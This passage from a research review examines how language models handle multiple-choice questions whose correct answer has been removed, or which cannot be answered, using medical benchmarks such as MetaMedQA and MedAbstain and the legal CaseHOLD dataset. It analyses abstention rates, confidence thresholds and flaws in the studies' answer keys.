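| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 69.6 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 59.3 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Kev-4B | 67.0 | 77.4 | 86.7 |
| GLiNER2.5-Decide | 24.6 | 40.4 | 87.5 |

The last column is better evidence than the raw drop because, like Kim and Jung's measure, it counts only questions that the model got right in their original form. The raw drop covers all questions, so a model that first got a question wrong and then picked "none" raises its second score, which makes the drop look smaller. GLiNER2.5-Decide's score even rose by 16 points, because it started at roughly the level of guessing and often picked "none". In the last column, the strongest models still accepted a wrong answer about 30% of the time.

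The measure counts a lucky guess on the original question as knowledge, whereas Kim and Jung required three correct answers out of three. It also still favors a model that tends to abstain whether or not a correct answer is listed. The two models with the best scores in the last column are also the two that improved, and they abstained on 24% and 60% of questions in the average dataset when abstaining was optional and a correct answer was always available.

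All three medical models did worse than the leading general models in the removal test. The MedGemma models also lost the most points in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test without options (38 and 40, compared with an average of 31). Medical training may have taught them to rely on the listed options. But they date from May 2025, so their age could explain some of the difference in the removal test.

### What the 70% average hides

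The figure of about 70% is an unweighted average across four datasets, and the results differ very widely between them. The published averages are enough to estimate how large the difference is.

Jev 1.13 originally answered 77.6% of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 12.0 points, and 16.2% of its results changed in one direction or the other, so 14.1% went from right to wrong and 2.1% from wrong to right. It therefore kept about 82% of its correct answers overall, but the average of its rates on the four datasets is only 70.1%. The average can be that much lower only if Jev lost a larger share of its correct answers on a dataset where it had few to lose. That dataset must be MedXpertQA, where it started at 33%, compared with 87% or more on each of the others.

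Solving for the rates at which the model noticed the missing answer gives about 10% on MedXpertQA, the hard dataset, and 90% across the three easier ones. The same calculation for D3-27B gives about 6% and 91%.

Neither number should be taken at face value. In one of the hospital coding questions, the patient has severe pneumonia, and the options are pneumonia, epilepsy, a skull or facial fracture and a lower-leg fracture. Once pneumonia is removed from the list, choosing "none" takes very little medical judgement. Many of the questions are like this, so a score of 90% is not especially reassuring.

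The 10% figure is probably too harsh. It is based on about 43 questions that Jev had answered correctly, and since its accuracy was 33%, some of those answers were surely lucky guesses. Some of the altered questions may also be unfair. Du and colleagues chose tasks with clearly distinguishable options, but they don't describe any check by a clinician. The clinician who checked the altered MedQA questions for Bedi and colleagues rejected nearly a third of them. With nine wrong options instead of three, one is more likely to be defensible. In one MedXpertQA question, a patient has described a plan to kill his father, and the police ask who is in danger. The correct response is to identify the father. With that option removed, nine remain, and "none of the above" is not obviously the best answer to a question about what to do next.

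Even so, unfair questions are unlikely to explain nearly all the failures on MedXpertQA. More likely, these models easily reject a list when its options are far from the correct answer but rarely do so when the options are close to it.

### An option to abstain

In a separate test of 2,501 questions from the four datasets above and two small ones, Du and colleagues left the correct answer on the list and added an option labeled "ABSTAIN". If a model abstains mainly on questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the questions it answers should rise.

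When given the option to abstain, the two versions of Jev did so on about 4.5% of questions in the average dataset. Their accuracy on the rest was only 0.3 to 0.5 points above their original accuracy on all questions, and this gain came only from leaving out harder questions. On the questions they still answered, both versions had been 0.1 to 0.3 points more accurate before the option was added. D3-27B and StartLux-27B became less accurate. Kev-4B gained 4.1 points, but by abstaining on 24% of questions.

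Jev 1.13 abstained on 260 questions, or 10.4% of the total, but its average abstention rate across the datasets was only 4.5%. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the abstentions were in the two datasets with 1,000 questions each. Jev had originally made only 99 mistakes in those two datasets, so more than 150 of its abstentions replaced a correct answer. It can have abstained at most about five times in the four smaller datasets, which include MedXpertQA, even though it had been wrong on two thirds of the MedXpertQA questions.

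Kimi K2.6 is a more extreme case. It withheld 1,727 answers. At least 1,226 of these were in the two large datasets, where it had originally made 115 mistakes.

This is close to the opposite of useful abstention. On the hospital coding questions, the models usually picked the right code when they had to choose one, so abstaining mostly threw away good answers. Abstaining there may still be partly excusable, because the answer key is whichever diagnosis the hospital happened to list first, and a cautious reader might reasonably say that an excerpt doesn't settle that.

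The test is also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, since it included none from OpenAI or Anthropic and let no model reason. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose "none of the above" for 73.9% of the MetaMedQA questions where that was correct, compared with 53.9% for Jev. GPT-6 Sol still chose another answer for about a quarter of them, although it was right on 94.6% of the questions that had a correct substantive option.

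### When the diagnosis was never on the list

In *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested models on cases less artificial than exam questions with the right option deleted. In these cases, the right answer was missing because the systems that drew up the list had not suggested it.

The models were given 70 difficult cases, 60 from published case reports and 10 from a hospital in Hamburg. Each case came with a list of 5 to 18 diagnoses that AI systems had proposed in an earlier study. The diagnosis that specialists had accepted was on the list in 52 cases and missing in the other 18. The models answered every case twice, first with the list as it stood and then with "none of the above" added at the end. These are the results with the added option.

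| Model | Correct diagnosis chosen (52 cases that list it) | "None" chosen (18 cases that don't) | "None" chosen wrongly (52 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Clef | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Laya | 1 | 9 | 32 |

GPT-6 Luna, which ran here as a decision model, was the best at recognizing when the right diagnosis was missing. It chose "none" in 4 of the 18 cases where the right diagnosis had been removed, and never when it was available. Laya chose "none" in more of those 18 cases, but only because it chose "none" most of the time, whether or not the right diagnosis was listed. GPT-6 Sol was by far the most accurate at diagnosis, but it never chose "none" in 70 cases.

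With only 18 cases, these rates are very uncertain. Four out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 45%, and zero out of 18 with a rate up to about 18%. But even the upper end of GPT-6 Sol's range is far below its 73.9% on exam questions.

There are at least three reasons for the gap. First, all the earlier systems had missed these 18 cases, so the newer models may not have known the diagnosis either. Unlike the removal tests, this study has no original version of the questions, with the correct answer listed, to show whether they did. Second, the wrong options are diagnoses that capable systems had found convincing, so they are better distractors than most examiners could write. Third, the prompt asked which option was the most likely diagnosis, and "none of the above" is an awkward answer to that question.

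The first two reasons make the test harder but also more realistic. Madrid-García and colleagues suggest that the natural diagnostic role of decision models may be to check candidates proposed by clinicians or other AI systems. Such a list will tend to lack the right diagnosis when everyone has missed it, which is when a check would be most valuable.

The models' probabilities were more useful than their choices. When "none" was not on the list, GPT-6 Sol, Jev and GPT-6 Luna each gave their answer a probability of 0.90 or more in only 1 of the 18 cases. A clinic that sent every answer below 0.90 to a doctor would have caught the other 17. But with GPT-6 Sol, it would also have sent the doctor 29 of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was on the list, and the model had answered 17 of those 29 correctly.

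### Faulty exam questions

Exam questions can also be defective even when nobody has altered them. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for such questions in four medical benchmarks by testing twelve models, ranging from weak to very strong, and finding the questions where none of them chose the recorded answer. This happened on 107 of 3,076 questions. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same other option.

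Agreement like that suggests a faulty answer key, though models trained on similar text can also share a mistake. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys without seeing how the twelve had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, went over every complaint. The complaint stood for 65 of the 107 questions:

- 18 had a wrong key.
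- 1 had an outdated key.
- 22 had another option that was equally defensible.
- 24 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

For comparison, the audit included 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly, and it found no faults in them. No doctor has confirmed the findings, so the individual verdicts are provisional.

One question in the rheumatology study, from a 2011–2012 Spanish exam, asks for the most effective way to prevent hip fractures. The official answer is physical activity, but GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Jev all chose bisphosphonates, a class of bone-strengthening drugs. Madrid-García and colleagues note that the official answer may no longer reflect current practice.

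Most of these faults still leave a correct option on the list. When the key is wrong, the right answer is usually there under another letter. Using such a question for a removal test can therefore penalize a model for answering correctly. Suppose the key for the hip fracture question is wrong and bisphosphonates is right. A researcher who replaced "physical activity" with "none of the above" would leave the right answer on the list and mark a model down for choosing it. A question with two defensible answers has the same problem.

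The audit of 612 questions, including 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, found 62 whose key was wrong or outdated or that had an equally good alternative. That is about 2% of the full 3,076, and the true share may be somewhat higher because most questions were not audited. Such errors are far too rare to explain failure rates of 30%. The best-answer convention is probably a bigger problem, since the clinician's check removed 32 of 100 questions.

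Some questions are missing information rather than a correct option. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 of the 1,273 MedQA test questions because they may depend on an image that the models never received, but did not check whether each image was needed. The best model made only about 40 mistakes on the whole test, so it must have answered at least 68 of the 108 correctly without the image. Many of the images therefore can't have been necessary.

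The wording of the replacement option sometimes makes a removal test faulty. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), for example, describes a test that replaced the correct option in 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and treated this as the right choice. But removing an option takes no information out of the question, so a model that knew the diagnosis would have good reason to reject the replacement.

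## Do models notice when a medical question cannot be answered at all?

When researchers remove the correct option from a list, a model can still work out the diagnosis and see that it is missing. Other questions have no answer at all, because they refer to an image nobody supplied or an organ that does not exist. MetaMedQA, a test by Griot and colleagues, includes both types, so it can show whether a model that handles one type also handles the other.

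### Two exits on the same test

Each of MetaMedQA's 1,373 questions offers four substantive options, "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The correct choice is:

- a substantive option for 1,096 questions;
- "None of the above" for 115 questions, which Griot and colleagues altered so that no substantive option is right;
- "I don't know or cannot answer" for 162 questions. Of these, 100 are about the fictional Glianorex and 62 are malformed, in some cases because they refer to missing media.

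Griot and colleagues tested twelve models and found serious weaknesses in all of them. In the results that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho quote from this study, GPT-4o chose "None of the above" for 46.1% of the questions where that was right, but "I don't know" for only 3.7% (6 of 162).

Prompts that warned of unanswerable questions raised GPT-4o's recall of "I don't know" to between 44.4% and 51.8%. The warnings contained no medical knowledge and didn't identify which questions were unanswerable, so GPT-4o could probably already spot many of them. But without its false-abstention rate, we can't rule out that the warnings just made it say "I don't know" more often on all questions, answerable or not.

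Two runs of MetaMedQA in 2026 measured both kinds of recall again. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran it in September and gave the models no warning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* reported a run in May in which each reply also had to state a confidence level and whether more information was needed. All figures are percentages. Those marked "about" are calculated from the model's overall accuracy and its two recall rates.

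| Model and prompt | Right when a substantive option is correct | Recall of "None of the above" | Recall of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no warning | about 86 | 46.1 | 3.7 |
| Jev 1.13, no warning | 86.5 | 53.9 | 10.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no warning | 94.6 | 73.9 | 8.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no warning, reasoning off | 93.2 | 69.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, asked if more information was needed | about 65 | 19.1 | 25.9 |
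| GPT-5.5, asked if more information was needed | about 91 | 67.8 | 56.2 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Sol, the results in the first two columns improved a lot, while those in the third barely changed. GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" less often than the 16.7% expected from picking at random among the six options.

Overall accuracy mostly hides this. A model that never used either exit could still score up to 80%, because 1,096 of the 1,373 questions have a correct substantive option. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes MetaMedQA in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks as a test of metacognition (knowledge of one's own knowledge), but scores it by accuracy. A model can therefore do well on it by knowing a lot of medicine.

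### How GPT-6 Sol can pass one test and fail the other

GPT-6 Sol chose "None of the above" 138 times in the September run, and 85 of those choices were right. It chose "I don't know" only 16 times in 1,373 questions, but 14 of those choices were right.

The prompt's wording probably explains part of this. It asked which option was "the correct answer to this question" and for the probability that each option was correct. "None of the above" can be a correct answer because it is a true statement about the list. "I don't know" is a statement about the model, and a model with a decent guess might reasonably treat it as false. The option also covers "cannot answer", but the model has to infer that this is meant to include questions with false premises.

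The two tasks also require different work. GPT-6 Sol can answer a missing-answer question by working out the diagnosis as usual and choosing "none" if it isn't listed. With an unanswerable question, it has to detect that this procedure doesn't apply, and nothing in the prompt suggested checking for that.

The published counts make it possible to separate the Glianorex questions from the malformed ones. This is how GPT-6 Sol answered them.

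| | Substantive option | "None of the above" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glianorex (100) | 63 | 28 | 9 |
| Glianorex, reasoning off (100) | 40 | 56 | 4 |
| Malformed (62) | 55 | 2 | 5 |
| Malformed, reasoning off (62) | 52 | 7 | 3 |

"None of the above" is a defensible reply to a question about an organ that does not exist, although MetaMedQA marks it wrong. If we count it as a pass, GPT-6 Sol passed 37% of the Glianorex questions, or 60% with reasoning off, and Jev passed 48%. These rates are much better than 9%, but below the 74% GPT-6 Sol scored when a real answer was missing.

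Oddly, reasoning made the model worse here. Perhaps the extra steps let it find reasons to choose one of the options. Each version ran only once, but a difference of 23 questions in 100 is too large to dismiss as noise.

The results on the malformed questions are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Sol picked a substantive option for 55 of the 62, but some of these answers may not be mistakes. MetaMedQA takes its exam questions from MedQA, and Freyer and colleagues' results imply that many MedQA questions that refer to an image can be answered without it. Some of the 62 are probably questions of this kind. If GPT-6 Sol could work out the official answer from the text alone, choosing it was sensible, and MetaMedQA's label is wrong. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used the published labels without checking them.

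### Confident answers to impossible questions

The 162 unanswerable questions make up 12% of the test but account for 148 of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors. The model gave high probabilities to most of these 148 wrong answers, so flagging answers with a probability below 0.9 would miss them. Across the whole test, it gave a probability of 0.9 or more to 180 wrong answers. Only 89 of its errors were on answerable questions, so at least 91 of the 180 were on unanswerable ones.

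Jev was much less confident when wrong. It made 346 errors, including 145 on the unanswerable questions, but gave only 48 of the 346 a probability of 0.9 or more. Sending every answer below 0.9 to a doctor would therefore have caught at least 97 of the 145, but the doctor would have had to review 47% of all Jev's answers. Still, Jev's probabilities contain information about unanswerable questions that is missing from its chosen answers. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho did not test whether a threshold could pick out these questions, so this lower bound of 97 is the best evidence available.

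### Why an older model did better

GPT-5.5 chose "I don't know" for 91 of the 162 questions, compared with 14 for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.5 was also about 4 points less accurate on the ordinary questions, so it is unlikely to be the better model in general.

The likeliest explanation is the extra question in the May run. Asking a model whether it needs more information suggests that some questions may lack information, much as a warning does. GPT-5.5's 56.2% is also close to the 44.4% to 51.8% that GPT-4o reached with an explicit warning. The result for GPT-4.1 nano points the same way. It is a small model that got only about 65% of the ordinary questions right, yet its recall of "I don't know" was three times GPT-6 Sol's. It is hard to believe that it is better at recognizing an impossible question. (Some of its "I don't know" replies may simply have been honest, since it knew less.)

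This comparison is inconclusive because it mixes different models with different prompts. Running GPT-6 Sol with and without a warning would be a much better test. It would also be cheap, since Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's whole September run of GPT-6 Sol with reasoning on MetaMedQA cost $3.13. They propose two remedies, a warning and a separate question about whether the information is sufficient, but they tested neither.

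### How an imaginary organ can have a best answer

GPT-6 Sol chose a substantive option for 63 of the 100 Glianorex questions, which is less strange once we know where the questions came from. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, describe the process:

1. A physician wrote a short overview of the organ, including its anatomy, its hormones and the diseases that affect it.
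2. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the overview into a textbook of about 35,000 words.
3. The same two models wrote exam questions from the textbooks, each with four options and one correct answer.

In the original test, the fictional textbooks supported an answer to every question. The models had not seen the textbooks and had no "none" or "I don't know" option, yet they averaged 63.8%. Two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, about what random guessing would give. They said that the terms meant nothing to them and that they had to guess.

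If a model can score 64% on made-up facts, the questions must contain clues to the answers. Griot and colleagues point to superficial cues, test-taking strategies and invented reasoning. For example, the intended answer may fit the wording of the question better than the other options do.

This matters for MetaMedQA because the same clues mislead models there. Models have learned from other exams to choose the option that looks best, and MetaMedQA counts that choice as a failure to notice that the organ is imaginary. The questions also look real, and the physicians rated their quality at 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7. An unaided doctor would probably still pick "I don't know" if it were listed, but no one seems to have tested doctors on that version.

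Newer models might also have read about the Glianorex, since the benchmark was already public when GPT-6 Sol's training data ended in April 2026. The model could have learned that the organ is fictional, which would help it notice that the questions cannot be answered, or it could have learned the textbook answers, which would make it less likely to notice.

### When the evidence itself is inconclusive

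In PubMedQA, a model answers research questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe", based on the abstracts of medical research papers. The model receives each abstract without its conclusions, which would reveal the answer. "Maybe" was the correct answer to 55 of the 500 questions that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used.

GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 14 of the 55 "maybe" questions (25.5%), and Jev correctly answered 15 (27.3%). But Jev was right on 85.1% of the "yes" questions and 84.0% of the "no" questions. The "maybe" questions made up 11% of all questions and accounted for 41 of GPT-6 Sol's 109 errors.

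With every question, the prompt defined "maybe" as meaning that the evidence was inconclusive or mixed and supported neither a definite yes nor a definite no, so this time the option was clear. Each model still chose a definite answer about three quarters of the time.

The answer key is less reliable here, though. A single human annotator agreed with it only 78.0% of the time, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether evidence is mixed or just weak. The annotator's overall accuracy was almost exactly the same as both models', but the annotator did better on a score that weights the three answers equally (0.722, compared with 0.654 for Jev), so the human was probably better at recognizing "maybe".

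"Maybe" also isn't quite the same as "cannot answer", because a reader who says that a trial's results are mixed has answered the question. Both are difficult because a model has to avoid choosing whichever definite answer has slightly more support.

### Deleting the fact that decides the case

A missing fact is a more realistic problem than an imaginary organ, since patients rarely mention everything relevant at once. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a test built from 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 questions from AMBOSS, a private bank of clinical exam questions. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini list the key facts in each question, pick the one whose absence would most obscure the known answer, and rewrite the question without it.

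Each question then appeared in four versions:

| | No option to abstain | Option to abstain added |
|---|---|---|
| All facts present | original question | tests for needless abstention |
| Key fact deleted | tests for doubt | tests for justified abstention |

This design is better than simply deleting facts and counting abstentions, because it shows how often the same model abstains when nothing is missing.

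Machcha and colleagues also used conformal prediction to measure doubt in models that had no way to abstain. This method turns a model's probabilities into a set of options that probably contains the right one. It needs some calibration questions with known answers (here, 30% of each dataset). For example, if a model gives the right option a probability of at least 0.15 on 90% of those questions, its prediction set for a new question consists of every option with at least that probability.

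In the appendicitis case, a model given the scan results might assign probabilities of 0.70 to appendicitis, 0.20 to diverticulitis, 0.06 to cholecystitis and 0.04 to pancreatitis, and its set would contain the first two. Without the scan, the probabilities might be 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and the set would contain all four diagnoses, reflecting the model's greater uncertainty.

Each option *y* gets the score 1 − *p*(*y*), and the set includes every option whose score is no higher than the 90th percentile of the right answers' scores on the calibration questions (0.85 in this example). Averaged over many questions, the set should then contain the right answer about 90% of the time, but only if the new questions resemble the calibration ones.

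### Does a way out matter more than a missing fact?

Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an option to abstain raises uncertainty and abstention far more than deleting a fact does. The table shows MedQA results for some of their models, prompted without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The first four columns give the average number of options in the prediction set, out of five, or out of six when the model can abstain.

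| Model | Set size, original | Set size, option added | Set size, fact deleted | Set size, both | Abstains, facts present | Abstains, fact deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 2.87 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 3.48 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.48 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.54 | 2.95 | 3.08 | 3.72 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 4.42 | 13.1% | 21.3% |
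| Qwen3 14B | 2.93 | 4.44 | 3.42 | 4.76 | 22.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.68 | 38.2% | 48.9% |

The conclusion holds for the Qwen models here, but not for the first four models, which were the most accurate on the original questions. For each of those four, deleting the fact enlarged the set more than adding the option to abstain did. GPT-4.1's set grew by 0.71 options with the fact deleted and by 0.11 with the option to abstain added. The stronger models apparently did detect that something was missing.

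Some of the growth from adding an option is also automatic, because there is one more option to include. GPT-4.1 nano is the clearest example. When it reasoned step by step, its sets contained all five options on every MedQA question, and all six once an option to abstain was added. That increase can't mean the model became less certain, because its sets already excluded nothing.

For abstention itself, the result of this comparison is partly true by definition, because a model can't choose an option that isn't listed. Adding the option is bound to raise the abstention rate from zero, and deleting a fact without adding the option can't raise it at all. The last two columns of the table give a more useful comparison, because the option is available in both. Deleting the most important fact raised abstention by only 1 to 11 percentage points in the open models. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 49% of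 the questions with the fact deleted, but it also abstained on 38% of the intact ones, so most of its abstentions were not due to the missing fact.

The four GPT models that Machcha and colleagues tested never abstained on any version of any question. This is likely because the researchers used a prompt in which they told the model that only one option was correct and that it should make its "best effort" to select it. That is accurate for an intact exam question but misleading when the key fact has been removed. Góral and colleagues found that instructions like this could stop a model from objecting even to plainly wrong sums.

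Worked examples seem to have given the models a hint about when to abstain. With four solved questions in the prompt, Qwen3 8B abstained on 6% of the intact questions and 29% of the damaged ones, compared with 8% and 13% without them. The gap also widened in most of the other open models. Machcha and colleagues used different examples for the two kinds of question. "Abstain" was sometimes the right answer in the examples for damaged questions, but never in those for intact questions. The models may therefore have been responding to the examples rather than to the missing fact.

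Two other parts of the results look unreliable:

- In the step-by-step condition without worked examples, GPT-4.1's MedQA results on the original questions are identical to four decimal places to its results on the damaged ones. One set is probably a copy of the other.
- Machcha and colleagues report that the Qwen models abstained slightly less in "thinking mode", as Kirichenko and colleagues had found for reasoning models. But Qwen3 14B's "thinking" accuracy on the AMBOSS questions, 45.8%, is exactly the average of its ordinary scores without examples (36.7%) and with them (54.9%). The same is true of the other Qwen models I can compare in this way, so these figures probably say nothing about thinking.

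### Does deleting a fact make a question unanswerable?

Machcha and colleagues treat abstention as the right response to a damaged question, but GPT-4.1 mini chose what to delete, and its deletions did not always make the question unanswerable. Human annotators reviewed 49 damaged questions and judged that an expert would decline to answer 38 of them (78%). A clinician could reasonably have answered the other 11 with high confidence.

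The models' scores suggest that even many of the 38 questions could be answered better than by random guessing. GPT-4.1 chose the original answer to 82% of the intact MedQA questions and still chose it for 69% after the deletion. If 22% of the damaged questions remained answerable, and GPT-4.1 got all of those right but guessed at random among five options on the rest, it would have scored about 38%.

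A likely explanation is that the remaining facts often still pointed to the right answer, as they do in the original appendicitis case when only the scan is missing. Memorization is unlikely to be the main reason. MedQA is public, so GPT-4.1 may have seen its questions in training, but the model's accuracy fell by a similar amount on the private AMBOSS questions, from 76% to 60%.

The annotators' standard was therefore different from the exam's. They were told to count ordering further tests as abstention, and a doctor who is 80% sure of appendicitis may well order a scan, while an equally sure exam candidate should choose appendicitis. Choosing the likeliest diagnosis is also reasonable for a model told to select the correct answer, so its failure to abstain doesn't show that it failed to detect the missing evidence.

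The Qwen models abstained on 7 of the 49 questions in the same human review, and the annotators agreed with 5 of those decisions. Machcha and colleagues report this as a precision of 71% and a recall of 13%, and infer that abstention is rarely unnecessary. But abstaining on questions picked at random would have given a precision of about 78%, because abstention was appropriate for 38 of the 49 questions. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the 11 where they didn't need to (18%). The sample is far too small to show that the models did worse than chance, but it provides no evidence that they did better.

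Majmudar and Filatova's linguistics puzzles avoid much of this uncertainty, because a program can check whether a needed word still appears anywhere in the puzzle. Medical questions have no equivalent check, because a symptom, a lab result and the patient's age may all point to the same disease, and deleting one can leave the answer fairly clear. It would help to have clinicians review every deletion and estimate how likely each diagnosis still is.

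### Asking for the missing fact

A doctor who lacks a decisive fact usually asks for it. None of the tests above gives a model credit for asking, because the model can only pick from a list. The May run of MetaMedQA comes closest, since models had to indicate whether more information was needed, but they could do so correctly without identifying what was missing.

MediQ, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns the exam question into a conversation. *KnowGuard* (2025) describes it as a system in which several AI agents work on a case together and are supposed to ask a follow-up question when they are too uncertain to answer. Abstention is then a step toward an answer rather than the end of the task, and a system that abstains too readily asks extra questions.

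*KnowGuard* criticizes tests of this kind for still relying mostly on multiple-choice questions, when clinicians usually have no list of answers to choose from. Before deciding whether to abstain, its system searches for evidence in a medical knowledge graph (a database of links between things such as diseases and symptoms) to identify the specific knowledge that is missing. The paper argues that retrieving whole medical documents gives a model too much material and doesn't show what is missing.

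Warner and colleagues also include two benchmarks, AgentClinic and MedR-Bench, in which a model works through a case over several turns with incomplete information. Their overall ranking combines these with many other tasks, so it doesn't show how often a model asked for the right fact.

MedAbstain could be adapted to measure directly whether a model notices missing information. Machcha and colleagues recorded which fact they deleted from each question and why it mattered. A researcher could let the model reply in free text, check whether it asks for that fact, supply the fact if it does, and see whether the final answer improves. Running the same procedure on the intact questions would show how often the model asks for information it doesn't need.

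## What happens in law when the right authority is not among the choices?

Lawyers can face this problem whenever they check a citation, but researchers have studied it far less in law than in medicine. The medical evidence includes several exams, a set of clinician-checked questions, and real cases in which the right diagnosis was missing from the list. In law, only one study seems to have removed the right answer from a list of authorities, and it used a single dataset of US case law. The other legal tests measure related skills, mostly on small samples.

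### From a citation to a multiple-choice question

A holding is the legal rule a court applied to the facts of a case. When US judges cite an earlier case, they often sum up its holding in parentheses. Zheng, Guha and colleagues turned 53,137 of these citations into a dataset called CaseHOLD in *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021). Each item is a passage from a court opinion with the parenthetical blanked out, followed by five candidate holdings. One is the holding the judge wrote. A program picked the other four from citations of other cases because they have similar wording. A law student got 94% right.

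CaseHOLD suits a removal test because its correct answers are a matter of record, which is not true of many legal questions. For their own removal test, Tam and colleagues accepted a question about the "reasonable person" standard in tort law but rejected one asking why the legal philosopher John Austin has been called a "naive empiricist". The listed answer to the second question is a reading of Austin that scholars could dispute.

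### Removing the true holding

Demir gave each of the 5,314 test items in CaseHOLD a sixth option, which states that none of the listed holdings is the one the case is being cited for. In 1,670 randomly chosen items (31%), he also replaced the true holding with the most similarly worded holding from another test item. He capped the similarity to exclude near copies, which might also have been correct.

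In one altered item, a court declines to introduce a remedy at a late stage just because, in hindsight, it looks fairer to the appellant. The court cites *In re Bernal*, a federal appeals case from 2000. The five listed holdings all concern remedies:

- A. The remedy sought under the Fourth Amendment is suppression of evidence.
- B. The remedy in a prison conditions case must address actual injuries.
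- C. There is no good reason to distinguish a claim raised too late from a remedy pursued too late.
- D. A retroactive award of benefits is a proper remedy.
- E. Rendition (a final judgment by the appeals court) is the remedy when there is no evidence.

Option C is the replacement, so the correct choice is the sixth option, "none". All six ordinary language models chose C, while three of the four decision models chose "none".

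The table shows the results for all ten models, in percent, starting with the lowest wrong-pick rate.

| Model | Original accuracy | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.3 | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.9 | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1 | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 72.2 | 60.8 | 9.5 |
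| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6 | 61.6 | 7.0 |
| Mistral Small | 70.9 | 65.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6 | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4 | 85.6 | 2.1 |

Random guessing among six options would be wrong 83% of the time, so Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4o mini did about as badly as guessing when the true holding was missing. They chose the true holding far more often than chance when it was listed.

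Jev has the lowest wrong-pick rate, but it chose nearly as many wrong holdings in total as Gemini. Across the whole test, Jev picked a holding about 503 times when none was correct and, judging by its overall accuracy, picked the wrong one about 460 times when the correct one was listed. That makes about 965 wrong holdings, compared with about 995 for Gemini. Jev also abstained needlessly about 955 times, compared with 153 for Gemini.

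Jev's needless abstentions were also poorly targeted. On items that still listed the true holding, adding the sixth option cut its accuracy from about 78% to 61%. So about two thirds of these abstentions replaced a right answer, compared with about 78% if Jev had abstained at random.

### Choosing the holding that fits best

Missing knowledge explains only some of the wrong picks. Judging by its accuracy on the original items, Gemini would have missed about 197 of the 1,670 altered ones even with the true holding on the list. It picked a wrong holding on 631 of them. So in at least 430 or so of those cases, it could have identified the true holding if it had been listed. The same calculation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives at least 940 of its 1,354 wrong picks. Demir has published every model's outputs, so someone could work out the exact figures.

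Demir's contamination checks give some idea of how the models find the true holding in the original items. Court opinions are public, so a model may have read them in training and be recalling the case instead of reading the passage. To test this, he had GPT-6 Luna rewrite 500 passages with fictitious case names and citations, and kept the 406 rewrites that passed an automatic check. He also tested the same items with only the cited case's citation removed, and with only that citation left in. These are some of the results, in percent correct. Random guessing would score 20%.

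| Model | Original | Fictitious names | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | 90.1 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 78.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.7 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 34.7 |

The last column shows that the stronger models know a lot of case law. But no model lost more than 5.7 points when it couldn't recognize the case, so the models mostly don't need that knowledge. They seem to choose the holding that best fits the passage, much as other models choose the best-looking option in business ethics or medicine. The checks can't rule out that the models saw these passages in training, however.

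That method works well when the true holding is listed. Otherwise, a model must either judge that even the best fit is not good enough or know what the cited case held. In the *Bernal* item, option C fits the passage fairly well because the court is refusing to add a remedy late, and C treats a late remedy like a late claim. A lawyer who had not read *In re Bernal* might reasonably choose C too.

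A lawyer could also look up the cited case, but the models had no access to the opinion. On items like this one, the test may therefore measure knowledge of the case more than the ability to notice a bad fit. It is unclear how common such items are, because Demir reports no lawyer's check of the replacements and no human score on the altered items. His contamination checks used only the original items, so they don't show whether spotting a missing holding depends on knowing the case.

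### What a threshold on "none" adds

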